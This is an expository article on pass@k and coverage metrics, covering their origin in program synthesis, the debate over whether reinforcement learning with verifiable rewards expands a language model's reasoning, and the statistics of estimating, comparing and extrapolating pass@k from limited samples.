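# What pass@k and coverage show about a language model's latent capability

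## Pass@k and the argument built on it

Pass@k is the chance that a language model produces at least one correct answer to a problem in k independent attempts. Researchers who build code-writing systems adopted it to measure how well a model does when a program can check its output. Since 2025, researchers have also used it as evidence of latent capability, meaning a skill that a model is said to have but seldom shows in ordinary use. This use grew out of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new reasoning skills or only makes it use the skills it already had more often.

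A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same problem in many different ways. Each complete output is called a sample. On harder problems, a model usually writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A verifier then marks the output right or wrong. For a math problem, the verifier typically compares the final answer with an answer key and ignores the chain of thought. It runs unit tests on programs and uses a proof checker for formal proofs.

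A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not trained further. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one way to train it further. The model samples several outputs for each training problem, a verifier marks each one as passed or failed, and a weight update makes the passing outputs more probable and the failing ones less probable. This doesn't require solutions written by people. The result is called the RL-trained model.

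For a given problem, let p be the success probability: the chance that one sample passes the verifier. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is about 92%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average pass@k of its problems, so its pass@1 is the ordinary average accuracy. Coverage is the share of a benchmark's problems that at least one sampled attempt solves, and pass@k is the expected coverage from k attempts per problem. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and use n and c to estimate pass@k for any k up to n.

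### From program synthesis to repeated sampling

The metric comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ line by line. It tried combinations of candidate lines, starting with the most probable, and compiled each program and ran it on test cases. They measured the "success rate at B", the fraction of tasks on which the system found an accepted program within B trials. This rose from 25.6% for the single most probable translation to 44.7% with a budget of 100 compilations. The formula above does not apply to these trials because they were steps in an ordered search.

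Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited the metric to that work, used the name pass@k and applied it to random samples from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 hand-written Python problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They also gave single-sample success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of the problems. Under the formula, the average pass@k for those three rises from 36% at k = 1 to 80% at k = 100, and pass@k for the hardest rises from 0.5% to 39%.

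The 70.2% score came from drawing many samples and keeping one that passed the tests, which "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" presents as an approximation of the repeated attempts and bug fixes in real programming. The paper also describes pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. Without the oracle, the score is much lower. Codex-S, a further-trained version of the model, produced a working function within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%.

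In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and distinguished coverage from precision, their word for how often a user can identify the correct samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub bug reports whose fixes can be checked with unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the cheaper DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

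Without an automatic checker, the extra coverage had very little practical benefit. On competition-style problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in success rate from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues also noted that any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples, so coverage is only meaningful in practice for a feasible number of samples.

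In all three works, a high score at large k meant that the model would solve the tasks if given many tries and a good checker, so the score applied to the model and checker together.

### The crossover

Pass@k took on its new role in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR at large k. Most of the models came from two open-weight families, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition for strong high-school students. The paper also used three coding benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems with images. In the coding tests, RLVR started from an instruction-tuned model, so "base model" there means only the model before RLVR.

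The models generated 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva (a set of quantitative science questions), and 1,024 on the harder competition sets AIME24 and AMC23. On Olympiad problems, the Qwen models generated 128 samples and the weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B generated 1,024. Base and RL-trained models answered the same prompts.

At k = 1 the RL-trained models were ahead, usually by a wide margin. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then tended to pass them. The crossover is the value of k at which the base model's curve overtakes the RL-trained model's. On Minerva the base model led by about 9% at k = 128.

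The clearest figures come from a model that Yue and colleagues trained themselves. They split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems with checkable answers, into 2,000 training problems and 821 test problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for its group. The scores on the test problems changed as follows.

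| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before RLVR | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 GRPO steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 GRPO steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 GRPO steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

During training, single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or roughly 43 of the 821 problems.

Two averages can move in opposite directions like this if training makes some problems nearly certain to be solved and reduces the success rate on others to zero. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. A base model has p = 0.05 on both, while the RL-trained model has p = 0.9 on one and 0 on the other. At k = 1, the base model scores 5% and the RL-trained model 45%. The RL-trained model cannot exceed 50% at any k, so the base model overtakes it at k = 14 and is above 99% by k = 100. Yue and colleagues found a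 milder version of this pattern when they plotted how often Qwen2.5-7B solved each Minerva problem. After RLVR, more problems had success rates near 1 and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of exactly zero.

The base model does not catch up with the RL-trained model in every comparison. On their project page, Yue and colleagues write that base models catch up on all benchmarks and in all model families "without exception" and eventually surpass the RL-trained ones, but their own comparison of six RLVR algorithms contains exceptions at k = 256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the base model scores 69.1%, level with PPO and RLOO (both 69.2%) and about five problems behind Reinforce++ (69.7%). On MATH500, all six algorithms score above the base model's 96.2%. These margins are small, and a benchmark on which every model scores above 96% leaves little room for a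 difference. The GRPO figures in that comparison match those of the 150-step model in the table, and with longer training that model fell to 95.4% on MATH500, behind the base model there too. The RL-trained model's deficit at large k therefore depends on how long it was trained as well as on the kind of training.

The wording of the conclusion has also changed. The abstract of April 2025 says that RL "does *not*, in fact, elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". The conference abstract, which NeurIPS (2025) reprinted when it made the paper a runner-up for its best-paper award, keeps "does not elicit" but limits the claim to "current training". In the slides for the conference talk, Yue and colleagues make the weaker claim that the gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary" and that there are "very few" problems that the RL-trained model can solve and the base model cannot. The data can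 support only "rarely", since a finite number of samples cannot show that something never happens. On the project page, they deny claiming that RL cannot take a model beyond its base, and leave open that larger models and more training data could change the outcome.

Other papers soon adopted the measure, including some that reached the opposite conclusion about RL. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME the curves cross for a model with 7 billion parameters, but that the RL-trained model stays ahead throughout for one with 32 billion. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studies models that use tools and finds the reverse of the crossover in one category of tasks, with the base model slightly ahead at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%) and the RL-trained model ahead by four points at k = 64. *Curriculum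 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 as a proxy for the "reasoning capacity boundary" and treats a rise in it as proof that a new training method moves that boundary outward. The papers disagree about which curve ends up higher, but both sides infer ability from the curves, although the cross-domain study advises caution because pass@k is sensitive to the sampling settings.

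### The five premises

That step is easiest to examine in pieces. Suppose that a base model's curve ends above that of the RL-trained model. To conclude that the base model already had the skills in question, and that RLVR added none, one has to accept five things:

1. The measured curve is close to the true probabilities. The curve is an estimate from n samples on a limited set of problems, only 30 of them in the case of AIME24.
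2. The successes are not guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and over a thousand attempts a model may simply hit it.
3. A right answer reflects right reasoning. A verifier that reads only the last line will pass a faulty derivation that happens to end in the correct number.
4. A higher curve means that more problems, and the same ones, are within reach. Pass@k is an average, and a base model could score higher overall while missing problems that the RL-trained model solves.
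5. A rare success is enough for having the ability. With p = 0.001, a problem adds 0.64 of a solved problem to the expected total at k = 1,024, though the model fails it 999 times in 1,000.

The first four premises are factual, and better experiments can test them. The last is partly a decision about what "ability" should mean, which more samples will not settle. The premises can also fail separately. A base model might reason correctly every time it succeeds, but succeed so rarely that few people would call it able. Or it might succeed often, but on a benchmark where the answers are easy to guess.

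### The case for the inference

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to measure the limit of what a model can solve by reasoning, rather than its practical utility. If a model solves a difficult problem at least once in k samples, they count that problem as within its "potential reasoning scope". If RLVR widened that scope, the RL-trained model should solve more such problems than the base model when both get the same large number of attempts. In their experiments, the RL-trained model mostly solves fewer.

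Pass@k is more informative than average accuracy or majority voting about whether a model can produce a solution at all. Average accuracy mixes which problems a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries on every problem in a benchmark scores 1%, and so does a model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Their pass@256 scores, however, are 92% and 1%. Majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among the samples, can hide correct solutions. If 10 of 100 samples reach the right answer by sound reasoning and 30 agree on the same wrong one, majority voting marks the problem as unsolved. Average accuracy and majority voting are better suited to cases where someone has to submit a single answer.

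Yue and colleagues accept the objection that, in theory, anything can succeed given enough tries, but they argue that the size of the probability matters. Random typing from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would produce one particular 200-token solution about once in 10^895 attempts, whereas the base models produced correct outputs within 128 or 1,024 attempts. As evidence against lucky guesses, they cite coding tasks, where a program must pass every unit test; mathematics benchmarks whose answers are roots, fractions or symbolic expressions; and a sample of chains of thought that they read themselves.

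The size of the probability also links pass@k to RLVR, because training can reinforce only what the model samples. In the Omni-MATH runs, the model wrote eight answers per problem at each visit, and GRPO scored each answer by how far its reward was from the group's mean. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. With p = 0.01, about 8% of such groups contain at least one success, so training that returns to the problem will eventually produce a correct answer to reinforce. With p at one in 10^10, fewer than one group in a billion contains a success. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a study of language models that can fill in tokens in any order, concludes that a high pass@k shows that a correct path lies within what the model samples and that RL can learn it, while persistent failure under a very large sampling budget suggests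 that the problem is beyond the model's reach.

AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their model, also trained with RL, had solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model had failed to solve in 64 samples. Yue and colleagues then kept sampling the starting model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. The four solutions had therefore looked like new abilities at least partly because sampling stopped at 64.

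The other result concerns distillation, in which a model trains on chains of thought written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and the distilled version had clearly higher pass@k at every k plotted. Further training can therefore raise pass@k even at large k, so the metric does not inherently favour base models. In these experiments, distillation produced that improvement and RLVR mostly did not.

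## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen and colleagues avoided it because its results can vary a lot between runs. They drew 200 samples per problem and used all 200 to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

### The unbiased estimator

If a model has produced n samples for a problem, any k of them are independent draws from the model, so the chance that they include a correct one is exactly the problem's pass@k. Scoring the subset 1 if it includes a correct sample and 0 if it doesn't therefore gives an estimate that is right on average but very rough. Averaging the scores of all subsets of size k gives an estimate that is still right on average but much less noisy. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives the estimator this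 way.

Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, k) subsets of size k, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of wrong samples. The share of subsets with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k samples are wrong, every subset of k samples includes a success and the estimate is 1. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. This estimator is unbiased for every k up to n, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator exists for larger k. The binomial coefficients can be huge (C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58), and *CodeGen* (2022), a paper on a family of code-writing models, describes computing the formula directly as numerically unstable. Software can instead multiply the terms 1 − k/i for i from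 n − c + 1 to n, which gives the same ratio.

Substituting c/n for p in the definition of pass@k gives a shorter formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but for k above 1 this plug-in estimate is too low on average. The failure probability (1 − x)^k is a convex (upward-curving) function of x, and c/n varies around its mean, p. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average, so (1 − c/n)^k is on average larger than (1 − p)^k. Subtracting it from 1 therefore underestimates pass@k on average.

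If one of ten samples is correct (n = 10, c = 1) and k = 5, then 126 of the 252 subsets of five samples leave out the correct one, so the unbiased estimate is 0.50. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. It is lower because it corresponds to drawing five samples with replacement, and five such draws tend to cover fewer than five different samples.

In a single experiment, the plug-in estimate can still be closer to the true value than the unbiased estimate. If p is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41, and the plug-in formula gives exactly that when c = 1. But about 35% of such experiments would produce no correct samples, and both estimates would then be 0. Averaged over all possible values of c, the unbiased estimate is 0.41 and the plug-in estimate is 0.35.

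The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some of it remained even when n exceeded 5k. With the plug-in formula, a model can therefore look better just because it was sampled more. Sample counts differ in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a Python benchmark, notes that the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples for open models and 20 for API models. The unbiased estimator makes such scores comparable on average, though a score from 20 samples is still noisier.

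### How much the estimate varies

Statisticians call an average over all subsets of a given size a U-statistic, and the theory of U-statistics gives its variance. For one problem and large n, Walder and Karkhanis obtain approximately

k² p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n.

Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the variance. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance and the typical size of the error, falls by about 30%. The large number of subsets doesn't reduce the error further, because they all reuse the same n samples.

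When n = k, there is only one subset of k samples. The estimate is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise, so its variance is P(1 − P), where P is the problem's true pass@k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k they plotted, so the last point on each curve is the share of problems with at least one success.

A single correct sample can change the estimate substantially when k is close to n. If only one of a problem's n samples is correct (c = 1), the estimate for that problem is k/n. On AIME24, with 30 problems and 1,024 samples each, one correct sample on an otherwise unsolved problem adds 3.3 points to pass@1,024 but only 0.4 points to pass@128. For problems that a model rarely solves, the right-hand end of the curve is the noisiest part, and it is also where researchers look for the crossover. The curve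 still looks smooth there because all its points are computed from the same samples, so their errors are correlated.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a formula for the exact variance at any n. The table applies it to an invented benchmark of 30 problems, each with p = 0.001, so the true pass@1,024 is 0.64.

| Samples per problem (n) | n as a multiple of k | Standard error of pass@1,024 (points) |
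|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 8.8 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10,240 | 10 | 2.2 |

With n = k, the benchmark score is typically off by about 9 points from sampling alone. This is close to the worst case of 9.1 points, which occurs when every P is 0.5. The error is usually smaller on real benchmarks because they also contain problems that the model solves almost always or almost never, which add very little noise.

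Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for k up to 100, which amounts to a rule of n ≥ 2k, and *CodeGen* uses the same numbers. Doubling n from k to 2k gives the largest reduction in variance per added sample, removing 63% of it in the table. A stricter rule of 4k reduces the standard error to 40% of its value at n = k, but for pass@1,024 on 30 problems it requires about 123,000 chains of thought per model. Stopping the curve at a smaller k satisfies either rule with fewer samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) draws 1,024 samples per problem on all five of its mathematics benchmarks to reduce the variance of its evaluation. That satisfies the 2k rule up to pass@512 and the 4k rule up to pass@256. However, a shorter curve may miss a crossover at larger k, which matters for the debate about RLVR.

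### Which of the published gaps exceed the noise

If two models generate their samples independently, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances. The error exceeds one standard error about a third of the time and two standard errors about 5% of the time.

With 30 problems and n = k, the standard error of the difference between two models' pass@k can be as large as 12.9 points. Yue and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems and its RL-trained version solved 19. This gap of 13 points is about one worst-case standard error, so on its own it is weak evidence that the base model has the higher pass@k.

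The Omni-MATH test set is much larger, with 821 problems, so the worst-case standard error is 1.7 points for one score and 2.5 for a difference. After 150 steps of GRPO, the model's pass@256 was 0.8 points below the base model's, which is well within the noise. After 450 steps the gap was 5.2 points, slightly more than two worst-case standard errors, so it is probably real. Pass@256 also fell at each checkpoint in between. On the 2,000 training problems, where the worst-case standard error of a difference is 1.6 points, it fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

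Of the six RLVR algorithms compared on the same test set, DAPO has the largest gap to the base model, at 2.1 points. All six gaps are therefore smaller than one worst-case standard error, and chance could explain them whether the RL-trained model matched, narrowly beat or fell short of the base model. In these data, the evidence that RLVR lowers coverage comes from the longer training run.

These calculations treat each model as fixed. Training again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and we can't measure that difference by drawing more samples from the first model. Walder and Karkhanis trained three models for each setting and reported the standard error across them. The Omni-MATH results include only one score per checkpoint, without a measure of the spread across runs.

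### Noise from the choice of problems

Sampling noise is the only kind that matters for the claim that one model would solve more of these 30 problems in 1,024 attempts. Claims about latent capability are usually broader, covering competition mathematics or reasoning in general. For those claims, the benchmark is itself a small sample of the problems that could have been chosen.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of noise. Let M be the number of problems and τ² the variance of the true pass@k values across the wider population of problems. If the benchmark's problems are independent draws from that population, the variance of the benchmark score is

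(τ² + average sampling variance per problem) / M.

Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the second term, while adding problems reduces both. In a simulated example with 20 problems and 20 samples per problem, Milletarì and Kundu put the standard error of the average success rate at 7.3 points. Sampling noise alone contributed 2.0 points. Treating the 400 samples as if each came from a separate problem gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

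When n = k, the total standard error depends only on the number of problems and the population average. For 30 problems and an average of 64%, it is 8.8 points whatever the mixture of easy and hard problems. If every problem has a true pass@k of 64%, all of this error is sampling noise, and enough additional samples per problem will remove it. If the model always solves 64% of such problems and never solves the rest, all of the error comes from which 30 problems the benchmark contains, and more samples will not help. Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. As Milletarì and Kundu note, the formula assumes that the problems are independent draws, which is doubtful when benchmark creators select them deliberately or when some of them are related.

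### Paired comparisons

Two models usually answer the same problems, so an analysis can compute the difference between their scores on each problem and average these differences, rather than compare the two models' averages. If a benchmark contains unusually many hard problems, both models score lower and much of the effect cancels out in the differences. The sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each model generated its own samples.

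Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, on business tasks that required software tools. On the 98 retail tasks, the average success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, each with a standard error of about 4 points. They report a paired gain of 3.9 points with a standard error of 0.8. If the two scores were treated as independent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 6 points, and the gain would look like noise.

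Across all five groups of tasks, the fine-tuned model had a clear advantage at pass@1, but at k = 5 and k = 20 the 95% confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without substantially increasing the number of tasks it could solve. The results are compatible with that conclusion, but an interval that includes zero is also compatible with a modest gain or loss in coverage.

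When n = k, each model either solves a problem or doesn't, and a paired comparison depends only on the problems that exactly one of the two models solves. On Omni-MATH, the 450-step model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model. If it lost 100 problems that the base model solved and gained 57 that the base model didn't, the net loss would be about 3.5 standard errors. If it lost 250 and gained 207, the same net loss would be only about 2 standard errors. Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH figures are averages and do not include the numbers of problems lost and gained.

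### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To compare two models on a 30-problem benchmark, an analyst draws 30 of its problems at random with replacement, keeps both models' results for each problem together, and recomputes the difference in pass@k. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. The interval reflects both the choice of problems and the noise from sampling each model's answers, because each problem's score already includes that noise. With only 30 problems, though, the interval is itself quite uncertain.

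One can also resample the attempts within each problem, but this works badly when k is close to n. If a problem has one success in 1,024 attempts, a resampled set of 1,024 attempts omits that success about 37% of the time, and the problem then counts as unsolved. The resampled scores are therefore too low on average, for the same reason as the plug-in estimate. A problem with no successes stays at zero in every resample, so the method assigns it no uncertainty.

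A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for p, which describes what values are plausible before sampling, and updates it with the observed counts. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the updated estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2). A credible interval is a range that contains p with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of p, averaged over the benchmark, and advises against naming a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because the intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a difference between the models.

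One study compared a Bayesian estimate with pass@k on 11 models and four sets of competition problems, with 80 attempts per problem. It measured how many attempts each method needed before its ranking of the models settled on the reference ranking. On the HMMT problems, the Bayesian estimate needed about 44 attempts on average, while pass@k (for k of 2, 4 and 8) needed about 70. On the BrUMO problems, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME24 and AIME25, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle on the reference ranking within the 80 attempts.

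The reference, however, was the Bayesian ranking from all 80 attempts, which with a uniform prior is identical to the ranking by average accuracy, so a method that estimates average accuracy has an advantage in this test. If two models' pass@k curves cross, pass@8 may rank them differently from pass@1 without either ranking being wrong. The results are a good reason to prefer average accuracy for a leaderboard based on a few dozen problems. They don't provide a better estimate of pass@k at large k, and in the dispute over RLVR the proposed measure would put the RL-trained model first, as pass@1 already does.

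One could still estimate pass@k from the updated distribution of p, but at large k the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, the estimated pass@1,024 for a problem with no successes in 1,024 samples is about 50%. That prior assigns only a 0.1% chance to a success probability below one in a thousand, which is unrealistic for a hard benchmark.

### Estimates from a few samples per problem

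A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the prior from the benchmark itself. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, assume that the problems' success probabilities p follow a mixture of one to four beta distributions, which are flexible distributions between 0 and 1. They choose the mixture that best fits the observed success counts, with a penalty for extra components. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted mixture then gives pass@k for any k, including k larger than n, and the same fit provides confidence intervals.

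The beta mixture method was tested on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded attempts per problem. The reported errors are for two measures related to pass@k: the chance that all k attempts succeed, and the average of pass@1 through pass@k. When both measures were estimated at k = 60 from only five attempts per problem, the plug-in method was off by 12.9 to 14.8 points on average, depending on the group of benchmarks. The beta mixture was off by 4.8 and 6.6 points on the two groups of mathematics benchmarks, which have 30 to 53 problems each, and by 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 graduate-level science questions. Having many more problems to learn the distribution from probably helps, although the models and question difficulty also differed.

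When k was no larger than the number of attempts, n, the unbiased subset formula was more accurate than the mixture in every comparison, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it for that case. The mixture is useful mainly when k exceeds n, where its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. It also cannot make up for a small benchmark. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five attempts each, the 95% intervals contained the value computed from all 80 attempts for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. Intervals that wide could not separate two models 9 points apart, the base model's lead on Minerva at k = 128, unless a paired analysis removed much of the uncertainty.

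## What zero successes show, and predicting beyond the samples drawn

Much of the dispute over RLVR concerns problems that one of the two models never solves. If all n samples for a problem fail, the estimated pass@k is 0 for every k up to n, but p may still be positive. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a correct answer has some chance of appearing unless the sampling settings remove unlikely tokens. The failed samples can only put an upper bound on that chance.

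### How large p can still be

The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If p were above this bound, fewer than 5% of experiments with n samples would have no successes. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For n = 1,024 the bound is 0.0029. If p were that high, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 10,000 attempts, since the chance of them all failing is about 2 in 10 trillion. But 1,024 failures are also compatible with p = 0, in which case the model would never solve it. For 8,192 failures, Wu and colleagues calculate a bound of 0.00037, which would still give a 97% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

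The 95% confidence level applies to one problem at a time. If a benchmark had 100 problems with p = 0.0029, about five of them would have no successes in 1,024 samples. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/30 gives a bound that holds for all 30 AIME24 problems at once, which raises it to 0.0062.

A claim that a base model cannot solve a problem is therefore relative to the number of samples drawn. Wu and colleagues accordingly define a model's "empirical support" as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once under a stated sampling budget and procedure. Sixty-four failures, for instance, are consistent with p as high as 4.6%, so it is unsurprising that AceReason-Nemotron's starting model later solved the four AIME24 problems it had failed 64 times.

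Even 10,000 failures on a problem do not prove that a model's success rate is zero. Brown and colleagues drew that many samples per problem from eight Pythia models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any problem. They suggest that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 7.1% of the problems with 10,000 samples each, although its average success rate was only 0.0002. That rate is below 0.0003, the upper bound on a Pythia model's success rate for each problem, so a Pythia model could still match it on any one problem. The combined failures do rule out a 0.0002 average across the whole benchmark, which would have produced about two successes per problem on average.

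### Why the counts cannot settle pass@k beyond n

No unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k is greater than the number of samples, n. An estimator assigns a value to each possible number of correct samples, c. Its average is the sum of these values, each weighted by the probability of that count, C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c). This sum is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of the higher degree k, so the two cannot be equal for every p. With a single sample, for example, the average of any estimator is a straight line in p, while pass@2 is the curve 2p − p². Walder and Karkhanis derive the general result from a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950.

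A biased estimator could still be accurate, and a benchmark has many problems whose results can be combined. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example where combining results works very well. Suppose a large number of coins are each flipped twice, and a quarter of the coins land on each of the four possible sequences. Nearly all the coins must be fair, because differences between them would produce more double heads or double tails. Two flips per coin are enough to determine the whole population here, even though they provide little information about any single coin.

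In general, n samples per problem are not enough to determine pass@k when k is larger than n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treat a benchmark's problems as random draws from a population in which p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one sample, varies. The average of p over that population is its first moment, the average of p² its second, and so on. They prove that the success counts from n samples per problem determine the first n moments and nothing else about the population, while pass@k depends on the first k. Pass@3, for instance, is three times the first moment, minus three times the second, plus the third, and two samples per problem do not determine the third. Adding more problems makes estimates of the first n moments more precise but does not determine any higher ones.

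The table compares two invented populations of problems. In population A, two thirds are impossible (p = 0) and the rest have p = 0.6. In population B, eight ninths have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 1.

| k | pass@k in population A (%) | pass@k in population B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 31.2 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 69.0 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 100.0 |

With two samples per problem, both populations produce no successes on 72% of problems, one on 16% and two on 12%. Even with a million problems, a researcher could not tell the populations apart from these results, although a model given enough samples would solve every problem in B and only a third of those in A. Drawing one more sample per problem would reveal the difference.

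Most sets of counts are consistent with a range of pass@k values when k is larger than n, and Singh and Singh show how to compute the exact ends of that range. They applied the method to the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues published. Treating each problem's observed success rate as its true p, they asked what 16 or 64 samples per problem would show about pass@1,000 if the number of problems were unlimited. The table lists pass@1,000, converted from the failure rates they report.

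| Benchmark and Llama-3 model | pass@1,000 from all samples (%) | Possible range with n = 16 (%) | Possible range with n = 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 93.3 | 83.2–99.9 | 93.2–93.4 |
| MATH, 70B | 96.9 | 92.5–100.0 | 96.8–96.9 |
| GSM8K, 70B | 99.8 | 99.5–99.8 | 99.8 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 28.7 | 22.5–49.7 | 28.7 |

With 64 samples the ranges are very narrow, so useful extrapolation is sometimes possible despite the theorem. The width depends on how difficulty is distributed across problems. On GSM8K, one problem had 13 successes in 10,000 samples and all the others had success rates above 20%, which makes the hard problem easy to isolate. But these ranges leave out the uncertainty from having only 127 to 140 problems. When Singh and Singh simulated 128 MATH problems with 16 samples each, a bound guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time typically gave a range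 of 58% to 100% for the 8B model's pass@1,000. That bound is deliberately loose because it uses only the share of problems with no successes.

The CodeContests figure also depends on how one treats problems with zero successes. The model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems. Setting p to exactly 0 for each of these 87 gives 28.7%. A standard statistical correction that gives them a small positive p raises the figure to about 32%.

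### Extrapolating with an assumed curve

To get a single prediction for k above n, researchers have to assume something about the shape of the coverage curve or the distribution of p. Brown and colleagues fitted coverage c with

c ≈ exp(a k^b),

where a and b are constants. For a curve that rises towards 100%, both are negative. The formula fitted most of their curves well, but it did poorly for some, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems. They chose it because a similar formula had described how GPT-4's coding performance improved with training compute, so a good fit over the measured range is the main reason to trust it.

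Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why such curves appear. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over a benchmark, the failure rate often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law roughly proportional to k^(−b) for some positive b. This happens when the benchmark contains enough very hard problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k, while most of those with p well below 1/k remain. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the share that remains is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this distribution of very hard problems produces the power law and, under mild conditions, that the power law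 requires it. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had also derived coverage curves from a mixture of easy and difficult problems.

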